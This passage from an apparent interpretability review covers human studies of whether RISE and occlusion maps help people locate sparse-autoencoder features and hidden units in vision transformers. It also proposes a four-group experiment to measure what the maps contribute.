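In the main experiment of Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, published in May 2026, participants did see maps made by hiding parts of images. The units were sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, people saw an image synthesised with MACO, nine top photographs, and a RISE map of each photograph, made by averaging over random masks. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people across this task and a second one, in which people described the feature in words.

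The researchers scored each click against the RISE map of the new photograph. A click scores 1 at the map's highest value, 0 at its lowest, and 0.5 at its mean. For example, if 70% of the pixels lie below the mean, a click on a pixel that ranks above 85% of the others is halfway in rank between the mean and the maximum, so it scores 0.75. This scaling makes scores comparable between compact and diffuse maps.

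The median score was 0.86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images, and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other five networks. So people can often find a feature in a new photograph after seeing where it was in others. Because they answer by clicking, they cannot eliminate a wrong answer as they could when choosing between two pictures.

However, everyone saw the synthesised image, the photographs and the maps together, so the scores don't measure how much the maps contributed. Without any references, someone who always clicked on the main object might also score considerably higher than 0.5, just as the object rule beat chance in the occlusion task.

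Using RISE for both the references and the scoring could favour people who had learned RISE's quirks. When the researchers scored the same clicks against maps from HSIC, another perturbation method, the results fell by 6 to 14 points, with ViT-B falling to 0.74. The order of the six networks stayed broadly similar.

Features were easier to locate in networks whose RISE maps were more compact, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across only six networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation map is and how well people predict the unit. Both results may be right, because an activation map shows where a unit is active, while a RISE map shows which pixels affect it.

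The study also gives a reason to test people's predictions rather than ask for their opinions. When people described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, even though that network had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested how much several attribution methods help people predict a network's final decisions. The study had 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios, and each method's usefulness varied widely from one scenario to another. A map that helps someone predict a classifier's label may not help them predict how a hidden neuron will respond, so hidden neurons would need their own tests.

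### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave occlusion maps of a hidden unit to one group and withheld them from another. The direct value of such a map to a viewer therefore remains unmeasured. The occlusion task needs only a few changes to measure it, with four groups judging the same units:

| Group | References |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Nine top photographs |
| 3 | The same photographs with their occlusion maps |
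| 4 | The same photographs with maps made for a different unit |

Only the reference photographs must have maps, because a map on the test photograph would give away the answer. The utility of the maps is group 3's accuracy minus group 2's. Group 4 is a control, since any highlighting may draw attention to the main object. If maps from the wrong unit help as much as maps from the right one, people have learned where objects tend to be but nothing about the unit.

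The test images need more care than in the earlier studies. Both occluders should hide about the same amount of the main object, so that the object rule is right only half the time. Their size should vary with the unit, and some should follow the outline of a part, such as an ear, instead of being square. Some photographs should activate the unit only moderately. It would also help to make the maps with one fill, such as grey squares, and the test images with another, such as inpainting, so that people can't succeed by learning how the unit reacts to the edges of a grey square.

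If the maps raised accuracy from 67% to 72%, an experiment would need about 1,300 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same unit are not independent. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had 900 answers per group.

It would be better to use those answers to test more units than to run more trials per unit. However, in a pilot with 80 units, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that testing 30 units fully gave a more stable average than testing all 80 with three trials on a single image each. The units should include some that depend on either of two parts, like the either-eye neuron, because their occlusion maps can be almost blank. Such a map might lower people's accuracy by suggesting that nothing in the photograph matters.
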